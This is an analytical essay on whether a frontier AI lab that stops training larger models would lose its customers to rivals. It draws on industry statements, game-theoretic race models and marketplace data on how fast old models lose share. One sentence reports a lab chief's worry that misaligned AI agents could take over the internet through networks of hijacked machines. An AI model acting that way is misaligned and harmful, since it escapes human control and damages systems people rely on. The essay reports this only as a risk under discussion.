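# Why an AI lab that stops training larger models may lose its market to rivals

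## What the argument says and what it assumes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. These labs sell access to their models. A customer sends text to a model running in a data centre and pays for the response. The customer may be a person with a monthly subscription or a drug company whose software sends millions of requests.

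A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that sets them. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. In later refinement, the model practises tasks and the training software reinforces whatever worked. The lab then fixes the weights and sells them under one name as a model version. A version's capability does not change after release, so a better product requires a new version. Customers pay for inference, which is running the finished model to answer users.

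A lab pays for all of a model's training before the model earns anything, and that cost doesn't depend on how many people later use it. Inference costs grow with use because every answer takes chip time, and customers pay at roughly the moment the lab bears the cost. This difference in timing is slightly less clear in practice, because labs reserve data centres well ahead of demand. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a lab decides its total computing power first, and that customers' demand then determines how much of it remains for training.

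The inference margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the computation that serves customers, but before paying for training. Amodei gave Patel an example, with numbers he called stylised, in which this margin is 75 percent. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. But in that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the successor. The company therefore loses $7 billion that year, although Amodei counts each model as profitable.

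### Two ways to lose

Why not skip the $10 billion? The argument that a lab cannot afford to runs like this:

1. Each new frontier model costs more to train than the one before.
2. A lab earns back much of that cost while its model is better than what rivals sell.
3. Rivals go on training, so within months one of them offers a model as good, or one nearly as good for much less.
4. Customers then move, or stay only at a lower price.
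5. A lab that continues must therefore keep paying for larger runs, and must accept whatever dangers come with stronger models.
6. A lab that stops saves the cost of the next run and is very profitable for a short time. Then its rivals' newer models take its market, and it has nothing new to sell.
7. So no lab stops alone, even if every lab would prefer that all of them stopped.

The training costs in step 5 are real. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI of the cost of the most expensive training run to date. After inflation, that cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimates have wide error and cover single runs, leaving out the cost of related experiments and salaries.

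Many of the people warning about the danger work in the labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so a lab can ignore it but must still pay for training. That is one reason to consider the danger of continuing separately from the expense.

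Both losing branches appear in Anthropic's S-1, the document that a US company files before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company as also telling investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

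Amodei's invented figures show that the second branch depends almost entirely on how fast the lab's monthly profit shrinks. If the lab in the example declines to train a successor, a loss of $7 billion a year becomes a profit of $3 billion, or $250 million a month. If rivals wipe out the margin after two months, the lab makes $500 million before its profit ends. If the old model keeps its customers for three years, the lab makes $9 billion, a respectable return on a model that cost $1 billion.

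### Who has put it this way

Dean Ball helped design the Trump administration's AI strategy and was working at OpenAI by July 2026. In June, he wrote that frontier models are enormously expensive to train and that "a significant fraction of that cost is recouped in the few post-release months" when they are broadly available. After that, "the models become sub-frontier, competition emerges, and margins compress" (excerpted on Willison's blog, 2026).

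Ball was objecting to the US government holding up releases, not to a halt in training. His remark supports only step 2, the short earning period, and is the plainest statement of that step by anyone close to the industry. "A significant fraction" means that the rest arrives later, and a compressed margin may still be positive.

A month later, Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing consensus among AI developers that the work may have to slow soon, and that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone." The article was prompted by "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 lab employees, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). According to the full text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" against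 slowing down on their own. The signatories asked for tools that would make a collective slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin.

Amodei's position, or at least his wording, has changed. In July 2025 Alex Kantrowitz of the Big Technology Podcast asked him when Anthropic would be profitable. According to The Singju Post's transcript (2025), Amodei answered that if models stopped getting better, or if a company stopped investing in the next one, there would be "probably a viable business with the existing models". Seven months later he told Patel that it should be clear why a lab doesn't just serve its current models and never train another: "you don't have any demand because you'll fall behind." Patel put it more starkly, saying that a lab that quit training would "make profit for two months" and then have no margins. Amodei didn't dispute the two months, but replied that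 the growth in training costs must level off eventually, because "at some point you run out of money in the economy."

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. In 2025 Amodei treated two different situations as one. If models everywhere stop improving, no lab is overtaken, and a business built on existing models could well last. If only one company stops investing, the others overtake it. Kantrowitz noticed this immediately and asked what would happen if open-source models caught up with a lab that had stopped. Amodei prefers to call these open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run or sell them. He called the matter a "red herring", saying that such a model still costs money to run and that what counts is whether it is better. His reply addresses a worry about free software, but not the problem of a lab whose model has stopped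 improving while someone else's, open or closed, has passed it.

Dubach puts the argument most bluntly in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, writing that labs are "locked into continuously releasing more powerful (and expensive) models" because open alternatives would otherwise match them at far lower cost.

### Three things people call stopping

A lab can stop making its training runs larger and still release new versions by training at the same scale with better data and algorithms. Amodei expects the whole industry to do this eventually, with each lab spending roughly as much on its next model as on its current one. A lab that does this avoids the growing costs of larger runs. Whether it falls behind depends on how much of the progress in AI comes from scale, a technical question that the usual form of the argument leaves out.

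A lab can also stop improving its models altogether and serve the ones it has. Amodei and Patel were discussing this case, and the reasoning applies at full strength only here. In a lone stop, one lab does this while its rivals continue, and in a joint stop, all the leading labs stop or slow together. Even a joint stop would leave buyers with an outside option, meaning whatever they can use instead of the leading labs' paid models, mainly cheap or open-weight models from companies that never joined.

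Delay is different from stopping. A government or a lab may hold back a finished model, as in Ball's complaint, and the lab then loses weeks of revenue from a model it has already paid to train. Or the lab may start its next run late, as Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining by at least six weeks in November 2026, which postpones both the spending and the model. What Amodei calls pacing is a form of delay. In his September essay he wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Amodei (2026) still held in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

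Evidence about one of these acts is a poor guide to the others. A lab that would be ruined if it alone stopped might come through a six-week delay unharmed, or do well if it kept training without making its runs larger.

### What has to be true

The argument starts from the premise that customers leave for better models. The revenue at risk is contestable revenue, which comes from customers who can easily switch to another model. In April 2026, Axios reported in *AI's endless game of thrones* that IT teams at several large companies were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could change provider. It also described the lead passing from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic in about half a year. Keeping the right to switch is easy, though, and many who keep it may never use it. Customers also differ in how much they value a better model. Amodei told Kantrowitz that if a model improved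 from undergraduate to graduate level in biochemistry, perhaps 1 percent of consumers would care, while a company like Pfizer might pay ten times more. By that reasoning, a lab that stopped improving its model would lose its pharmaceutical accounts long before its casual chatbot users.

The argument also assumes that rivals will catch up soon. A lab's capability lead is the gap between its best model and its rivals' best, measured in benchmark points or months. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei put the gap between US frontier labs at "rarely more than a few months" and their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. The lead over Chinese models is surprisingly small given the difference in resources. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers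 Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One possible explanation is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If followers depend heavily on distillation, they can catch up with a lab that has stopped, but to overtake it they need another lab that is still advancing, and several would remain if only one lab stopped.

The argument also depends on the quality-adjusted price, which is the price of a fixed level of capability rather than of the newest model. Amodei said in 2025 that he expected the cost of "a given level of intelligence" to fall while the price of frontier models stayed about the same. A frozen model has a fixed level of capability, so the price its owner could charge would fall even if no customer left. But the owner's costs would fall too. Amodei said in the same interview that Anthropic often finds improvements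 that make its models 50 percent more efficient, and a lab that had stopped training could presumably keep finding them. For the argument to work, rivals have to push prices down faster than the lab can cut its own cost of serving the model.

Whether the profit from stopping lasts depends largely on how quickly those three things happen, but that profit must also be compared with what the lab would have earned by continuing. Ball has made a second argument that counts against the first. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports his view that cheap open-weight models weaken the incentive to pay for the next expensive training run. Fast imitation hurts a lab that stops, but it also shortens the time the next model has to earn back its cost. If imitation became fast enough, continuing would be the worse choice. Labs would no longer be trapped into continuing,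 and nobody would want to fund frontier models.

The premise people repeat most often is that no lab can slow down alone. It combines a commercial claim, that the lab would lose its customers, with a safety claim, that its sacrifice would achieve little. Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI systems that improve themselves apparently made both claims. In Fudan University's summary of the report, a lab that pauses alone falls behind technically and commercially without reaching its safety goals. The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* disputes the safety claim, arguing that this claim leaves out many effects a lone pause might have. Even if the post is right, the commercial claim could still be true.

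The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." He has a point that labs can stop. No law forces a lab to train, and Amodei himself says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, and the company is still there. The premise that a lab cannot slow down alone must therefore mean that it would lose more than its owners and investors will accept. Most of the people who say this run these labs, work for them or raise money for them, and they would have reason to say it whether or not it was true.

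## Theory: what models of races and investment predict

How much a lab loses by stopping depends on what its rivals do, and their choices depend partly on what they expect the lab to do. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such interdependent decisions. A hypothetical market with two labs is enough to show when competition forces a lab to keep training larger models and when it doesn't.

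### Two labs and one market

Suppose two labs compete in a market that yields $10 billion a year in profit before training costs. If their models are equally good, each lab gets $5 billion. If only one trains a new model, it gets $9 billion and its rival gets $1 billion. Training a new model costs $3 billion.

If neither lab trains, each ends the year with 5. A lab that trains alone takes in 9, spends 3 on training and ends with 6, so it has a reason to train. If its rival is training too, the lab takes in 5, spends 3 and ends with 2, which is still better than the 1 it would have had by not training. Each lab therefore trains regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end with 2 when they could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other, although both would do better if both kept quiet.

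If the cost of training rises to 5, a lab that trains alone ends with 4, which is less than the 5 it had. A lab that trains when its rival also trains ends with nothing, but would have kept 1 by not training. So neither lab trains, even without an agreement.

Better models may also bring in new customers. If the bill is 3 again, but the market's profit grows to 18 when both labs train, each lab takes 9, pays 3 and ends with 6. The labs behave as they did in the prisoner's dilemma, but the race now leaves each of them better off by 1, because a joint stop would leave each with 5.

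The general condition needs three quantities. Let d be the profit that changes hands when one lab trains and the other doesn't, which is 4 in the example. Let G be the growth in the market's profit when both train, and c the training bill. A lab gains by training alone if c is less than d. The race leaves both labs worse off if c is more than G/2, each lab's half of the growth. The trap therefore exists only when

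G/2 < c < d.

The labs face a prisoner's dilemma only if the training bill is smaller than d, the profit at stake between them, and larger than G/2, each lab's half of the market's growth. When the market grows to 18, G/2 is 4, the same as d, so no training bill can meet both conditions.

A large training bill is therefore weak evidence of a trap. Raising the bill makes the race more wasteful only up to d, beyond which the dilemma disappears. The condition also depends on the assumption that two labs with old models would keep earning 5 each. If cheap open-weight models reduced that to 2, the labs would be no better off stopping together than racing.

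### Chicken and the stag hunt

Small changes to the same numbers produce different games. Each figure in the table is what a lab has left after paying for training. Where only one lab trains, its figure comes first.

| Game | Training bill | Market if both train | Both train | One trains | Neither trains | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 10 | 2 each | 6 and 1 | 5 each | Both train |
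| Training too dear | 5 | 10 | 0 each | 4 and 1 | 5 each | Neither trains |
| Race that pays | 3 | 18 | 6 each | 6 and 1 | 5 each | Both train |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 14 | 2 each | 4 and 1 | 5 each | Both train, or neither does |
| Chicken | 3 | 6 | 0 each | 6 and 1 | 5 each | Exactly one trains |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither lab can do better by changing only its own choice. The stag hunt has two stable outcomes, one in which both labs stop and one in which both train. Each lab wants to stop if it is confident its rival has stopped, and to train if it fears its rival is training. Both labs prefer the outcome in which neither trains, but they may both train anyway.

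What a joint stop would require depends on which game the labs are playing. In a stag hunt, they need only believe each other's promises to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, that belief makes things worse, because a lab that is certain its rival has stopped gains most by training. At Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. The exchange fits a prisoner's dilemma just as well, because a lab in either game would welcome a joint pause, and Amodei's worry about enforcement suggests that he thinks somebody would cheat.

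The labs are playing chicken if they believe that two new models at once would set off a price war. In the table, the war shrinks the market's profit to 6, and two labs that both train end with nothing. Each lab wants to be the only one that trains, but if its rival is going to train, it does better to stop and keep 1 than to train and get 0. A lab can therefore try to commit to training first, perhaps by signing data-centre contracts that it can't cancel, so that its rival sees no point in following.

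### When money is already spent

The labs in these games choose once, before they have spent anything, whereas real labs have been spending for years. Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described an auction that shows how past spending can affect later choices. The auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing.

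Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) considers a point in the game where one player has bid 95 cents and the other a dollar. If the first player quits, she loses 95 cents, but if she bids $1.05 and wins, she loses only 5 cents. So she bids, and her rival then faces the same choice. Shubik tried the game at parties and reported that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon".

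The player who has bid 95 cents can raise her bid without committing the sunk-cost fallacy, which is spending more because of what one has already spent. Her 95 cents is gone whatever she does, and she is weighing another ten cents against a chance at a dollar. Her earlier bids keep her in because she needs only ten cents more to take the lead, while a newcomer would have to pay the whole $1.05. A lab with last year's model, a trained staff and working software is in much the same position, because its next version costs less than an outsider would have to spend to match it.

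Escalation isn't inevitable, even among bidders who calculate. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, proved that fully rational bidders never pay more than the prize on average. In one of the equilibria they found, with bids rising in five-cent steps, the trailing bidder raises 90 percent of the time. Raising costs her another ten cents and gives her a one-in-ten chance that her rival quits and she wins the dollar, so on average she neither gains nor loses. In another equilibrium, the bidding ends after the first five cents because everyone expects a second bid to start a bidding war. On this view, the ruinous auctions at Shubik's parties may have happened because the bidders failed to settle on one of many possible outcomes.

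With three bidders, the one in last place may take the lead if she isn't too far behind. This resembles the AI frontier, where the lead keeps changing hands, more than an auction with two bidders does. The auction still gives bidders worse prospects than labs have, because a losing bid earns nothing, whereas a model that leads for four months earns four months of revenue. The prize in the AI market has also been growing while the labs compete for it.

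### When the game repeats

Labs decide repeatedly whether to train. Suppose the two labs play the prisoner's dilemma every year and have both stopped, on the understanding that if either trains, both will train every year from then on. Game theorists call such a threat a grim trigger. A lab that cheats earns 6 in the first year and 2 in every later year, instead of 5 every year. Cheating therefore gains it 1 now and loses it 3 in each later year, so it does better to hold back as long as it values next year's profit at more than a quarter of this year's, as almost any business does.

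Labs still need new tools for slowing down together, partly because they can train models in secret. If a lab can cheat for two years before its rival responds, it will be deterred only if it values profit next year more than half as much as the same profit this year. That threshold rises the longer the training stays secret. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a fuller model in which a lag between building a capability and deploying it makes restraint harder to sustain.

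The threat of retaliation also works only if labs expect to keep competing. If everyone knows which year is the last, no lab will hold back in that year, so the threat of losing that restraint can't deter anyone the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The belief that AI will soon reach a decisive threshold similarly weakens the threat, because a lab that expects the first company across it to win for good has little reason to fear retaliation.

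### Models of the race to powerful AI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries, such as the United States and China, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI first, and each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety.

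The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than half. And if either accelerates, both bear a cost C, which covers misuse, loss of control and war. (The report writes it as a small c, which here already stands for the training bill.) A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when

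(0.5 − x)(A − B) > C.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is a quarter, accelerating alone is worth 20 before counting the danger. If C is 10, both countries accelerate and each expects 50, instead of the 60 each could expect if both kept to the baseline pace. If C is 30, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which neither country would accelerate first, but each would accelerate if it expected the other to.

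A lab that stops no longer pays the training bill, but a country that holds back alone still bears the whole of C, because its rival's haste endangers both. It is also more likely to lose the race. In the RAND model, therefore, no amount of danger makes it worthwhile to hold back against a rival that accelerates, whereas in the two-lab market a high enough training bill makes it worthwhile to stop alone. An executive could truthfully say that the danger alone gives the company no reason to stop by itself, even when the training bill does.

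Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which each country earns something from ordinary AI along the way. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, those earnings dominate. A grim trigger strategy can then keep both countries at the baseline pace, provided they earn more when both go slowly than when both rush. As AGI seems closer, the prize for being first counts for more and restraint gets harder. One limitation they list is that a follower might benefit from the leader's efforts. If followers can copy cheaply, A − B shrinks, and so does the reason to race.

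*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams that trade safety for speed. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

Suppose the maximum capability is 1, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the risk is 80 percent. If every team can see every capability, the risk rises to 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.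 Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions heavily, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Teams cannot drop out in this model, but its formula also gives the risk with fewer teams. With no information, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 67 to 50 percent, which counts against the claim that a lab's withdrawal would achieve nothing for safety. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives less reason for optimism. It models three labs that race through a dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch that period to 69 months. If one lab adopts the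 slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds every lab. A withdrawal could well reduce risk a little and still not seem worthwhile to the lab that withdraws.

Knowledge of rivals has a different effect in Armstrong's model than in repeated play, where labs must watch each other for a joint stop to last, because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once and can't respond to what they see. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms can respond to each other. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and pushing the frontier forward risks ending both firms' profits for good. When that risk is low, a firm continues whatever its rival does, but when it is high, the firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, the race ends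 at a predictable point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will follow. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster.

The outcome also depends on trust, not only on how well firms can observe each other. Each firm in that model may suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops. When the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race to the end, and better monitoring can at first do harm, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and restart. In their model, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are possible when it is intermediate, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high.

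These models support the claim that fear of a rival can keep a company in a dangerous race. They give much less support to the claim that the company will go broke if it leaves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, development has no direct cost, and both firms make more money when they advance equally. In Gan's model, serving customers adds nothing to a lab's payoff. The teams in Armstrong's model and the countries in RAND's don't pay for training.

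*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is closer to the commercial question. It derives a "suicide region" in which competition makes firms invest as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. The two-lab market can produce something similar without any catastrophe. Suppose each lab has irrevocably committed to spend 4 on data centres. If both train, each ends at −2, but a lab that stops while the other trains ends at −3. Both therefore keep training at a loss, because neither can do better by stopping alone.

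### What economists have found about firms that stop

Economists have long studied why firms invest in better products. Four of their results apply to an AI lab that stops training larger models, but they don't all lead to the same conclusion.

Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared a monopolist's incentive to innovate with an outsider's. Suppose a secure monopolist earns 9 from its old model and would earn 12 from a new one. It would gain only 3 from the new model, because the other 9 replaces profit it already had. A newcomer would gain the full 12. If training cost 4, the monopolist would stop, because it would lose money by training the new model. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect, and it predicts that a leader nobody can challenge will be slow to innovate.

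Frontier labs don't have that kind of security. Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent, and he treated a temporary monopoly that new firms could attack with their own innovations as closer to competition. A lab about to be overtaken compares 12 with whatever it would earn after its rival overtakes it. The replacement effect is more relevant to a joint stop. If the leading labs all stopped training and kept earning from their existing models, a company outside the agreement with no AI profits to lose would have the strongest reason to train. Arrow's ranking also holds less firmly for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones. In the model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist has more reason to launch a better product than a firm that would have to sell it against a rival's old one, so even a secure leader might keep training.

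Competition can lead some firms to invest more in innovation and others to invest less. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) measured innovation in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994 by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later inventors cited often. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argue that a firm's incentive to innovate depends on how much more it would earn by innovating. When two firms have similar technology, competition lowers their current profits, so each has a lot to gain by pulling ahead. A firm that is already behind has little profit to lose, so tougher competition mostly reduces its reward for catching up, and it invests less.

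A lab that stops training larger models would start out level with its rivals, when it has the strongest reason to train. It would then fall further behind each month, and the case for starting again would weaken. A pause could therefore become an exit that nobody decided on. In Ødegaard and Zheng's dollar auction, likewise, the last-placed bidder tries to catch up only while the gap is below a certain size. It is doubtful how well this applies to AI, because the evidence is old and comes mostly from industries such as steel, textiles and cars. When the economists used research spending instead of patents, they had too few firms for a statistically significant result. Distillation may also make catching up easier for a lab than for a carmaker.

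The economist John Sutton asked why a few firms dominate some industries however large the market grows. If entering a market costs a fixed 2 and firms share a total profit of 10 equally, there is room for five firms. If the profit doubles, there is room for ten. But where buyers mostly choose the best product, firms in a larger market spend more to make theirs the best. If this doubles the cost of entry along with the profit, there is still room for only five. Sutton called such costs endogenous sunk costs, endogenous because competition between the firms sets them and sunk because a firm that leaves can't recover the money.

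Endogenous sunk costs would cancel the labs' gains from market growth. When the market grew to 18, each lab came out ahead because training still cost 3. If rivalry raises that cost to 7, each lab ends with 2 again, and dropping out would leave it with 1. A lab that sat out a few rounds would also face a higher training cost on its return than the one it had declined to pay. This depends on buyers choosing models for their quality. If many of them are content with last year's model, extra spending wins few customers and training costs stop escalating. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) also predicts that only a few companies will make the most advanced models, but for different reasons. Large labs spread their costs over more users, and one general-purpose model can serve many industries. Those advantages favour large labs even if each training run is no larger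 than the last.

The last of the four results concerns the sales a successful lab takes from its rivals. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) studies markets where each new firm must pay a set-up cost and takes some of its sales from existing firms, which the paper calls the business-stealing effect. The entrant counts these sales as a gain, although for the industry they are only a transfer, so too many firms enter. In one example, seven firms enter when three would be best for society, and thirteen enter when five would be best.

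The lone trainer in the two-lab market gains 4, all of it from its rival, and spends 3 to get it. So when one lab stops, its rivals gain most of what it loses, and the industry as a whole loses little. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate that newer models from rivals take about four fifths of the revenue share that an ageing frontier model loses. Labs might therefore gain by stopping together, but the public might not. Mankiw and Whinston showed that a market may attract too few firms when products differ, because an entrant can't charge buyers for the full value of the variety it adds. In the two-lab market, a joint stop raises each lab's profit from 2 to 5 but leaves customers with last year's models.

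### The sizes of the payoffs

The trap in the original example disappears if fewer customers are willing to switch. If a lab that trains alone takes 7 instead of 9, and its rival keeps 3, training gains the lab only 2 in profit, which is less than the training costs. The lab would end with 4 instead of the 5 it had before, so neither lab trains. Whether 9 or 7 is more realistic can't be worked out from game theory and has to be settled with evidence about customers.

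Gan's model uses real units such as months, but it doesn't provide the missing number either. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then worked out how much they must care about winning to behave that way. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger explain less than a tenth of the haste, and Gan attributes the rest to the commercial prize. The strength of the prize is therefore fitted to an assumption about how labs behave. In versions where the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no prize of any strength leads labs to put half of their computing power into research.

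The cost of training a model is uncertain too, because some of what a lab spends on one model pays for know-how that helps it build the next. A lab that stops training larger models saves the money, but its know-how becomes outdated. According to Zhang and colleagues, no developer discloses how its spending divides between the current model and know-how for later ones.

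## Marketplace data: how fast an unchanged model loses its customers

When one lab trains and another doesn't, how much of the market changes hands depends on customers. OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer through one connection, publishes unusually detailed data on which models its customers use. A programmer who has built an app on one model can switch to another by changing one piece of text in the code. The site reports how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, each model handles every week.

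Zhang and colleagues rebuilt that record from 437 archived copies of the site's rankings and, for the latest weeks, from its official data feed. They followed 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, and multiplied each version's tokens by its list prices to get its weekly revenue. To measure capability, they combined test results from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking organisation, into a single scale. One unit on that scale is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models on sale differ. Most of the rates below are for frontier versions, which they define as those that ranked in the top tenth of available models when released.

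### Half the share in twelve weeks

New versions take a few weeks to catch on, so the economists measure the decline from four weeks after a version's first sales. From then on, the median frontier version loses half of its share of the platform's revenue in 12 weeks and three quarters in 20. After a year it has about 4 percent of the share it started with. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, reached 18 percent of all revenue on OpenRouter but had less than 1 percent a year after launch. Customers leave long before the labs stop selling a version, since the median retirement notice comes 11 months after release, when the version has 2.5 percent of its peak share.

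How fast an unchanged model loses share varies widely with what people use it for. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, and the table shows eight of them. The last column assumes that a version keeps losing share at the same rate for a full year.

| Use | Part of all classified tokens | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share | Share left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 1–2% |
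| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 8% |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 9% |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 29% |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 15% |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks | 20% |
| Translation | 0.9% | no measurable loss | all of it |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 39% |

In 2026, models more than a year old handled 12 percent of translation tokens but only 0.2 percent of programming tokens. A coding agent that relies on a weak model produces broken software, so its makers have good reason to replace the model quickly, while translators seem content with what they have. A lab that stopped training larger models would therefore feel the effects within a couple of months if it sold mainly to programmers, but perhaps not for a year if it sold mainly to translators. Translation is a small market on OpenRouter, though, with less than 1 percent of the traffic.

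These averages could also arise if apps kept using an old model but lost their own users to apps built on newer ones. Zhang and colleagues checked this with records from 277 apps. Frontier versions lost share inside individual apps at about 5.5 percent a week, close to their 7 percent rate across the platform. Apps that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest. So the decline came from app makers replacing the model.

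A new frontier version typically becomes one of an app's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the platform. Buyers take longer to respond fully to a better alternative, because they first have to test it on their own work and adjust their software. About a third of their eventual response occurs within three weeks, and two thirds within about two months.

### Who takes the customers

The economists' evidence that rivals' newer versions take about four fifths of the lost share is less direct than their evidence for the decline itself. Months with a strong rival release are hard to compare with months without one, because a leading model faces a comparable new rival more than once every two weeks. A version's share fell by an average of 23 percent in the four weeks after such a release, and by 21 percent in the few four-week periods without one. Versions also did not lose more share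 when the new rival was better, at least among models of roughly comparable capability.

A version's share can fall because it has become less attractive or because the alternatives have become more attractive. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices keep a constant appeal. Any fall in the combined share of those versions then measures how much everything else has improved, and the sales data show which products gained. With an age cutoff anywhere from 12 to 45 weeks, rivals account for 76 to 90 percent of the loss. With a one-year cutoff, the figure drops to 53 percent, although too few versions are that old for the estimate to be reliable. If buyers simply tired of all old models at once, the method would wrongly count that as a gain by rivals.

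Other studies of the same marketplace fit the four-fifths figure less well. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily usage around the release of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, while usage of the leading models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious change. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found the same pattern when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced 3.7. They also found that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share within a week, partly because a popular coding app offered it free, but usage of the other top models did not visibly fall.

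Releasing no successor probably protects a lab only a little, even if its worst competitor is its own next model. Demirer and colleagues looked at only 20 days on either side of each release, but rivals' gains build up over a year. When Zhang and colleagues allowed a developer's versions to compete more closely with each other than with outsiders' models, the developer's own successors took about a third of the loss, but rivals still took 79 percent. These shares add to more than 100 percent because the old version's own appeal, measured this way, rose and offset some of the loss. People who moved from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 wanted a better model, and some of them would have looked elsewhere if Anthropic had not offered one.

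Anthropic earned more than any other developer on the platform in 106 of the 116 weeks to May 2026. Each of its versions lost customers over time, but it kept the lead by releasing new ones. Anthropic made eight of the 30 frontier versions released in that period, and the median one of the eight came out a week after a rival's. Its position was less secure when measured by tokens, of which Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025.

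### From individual choices to a rate of loss

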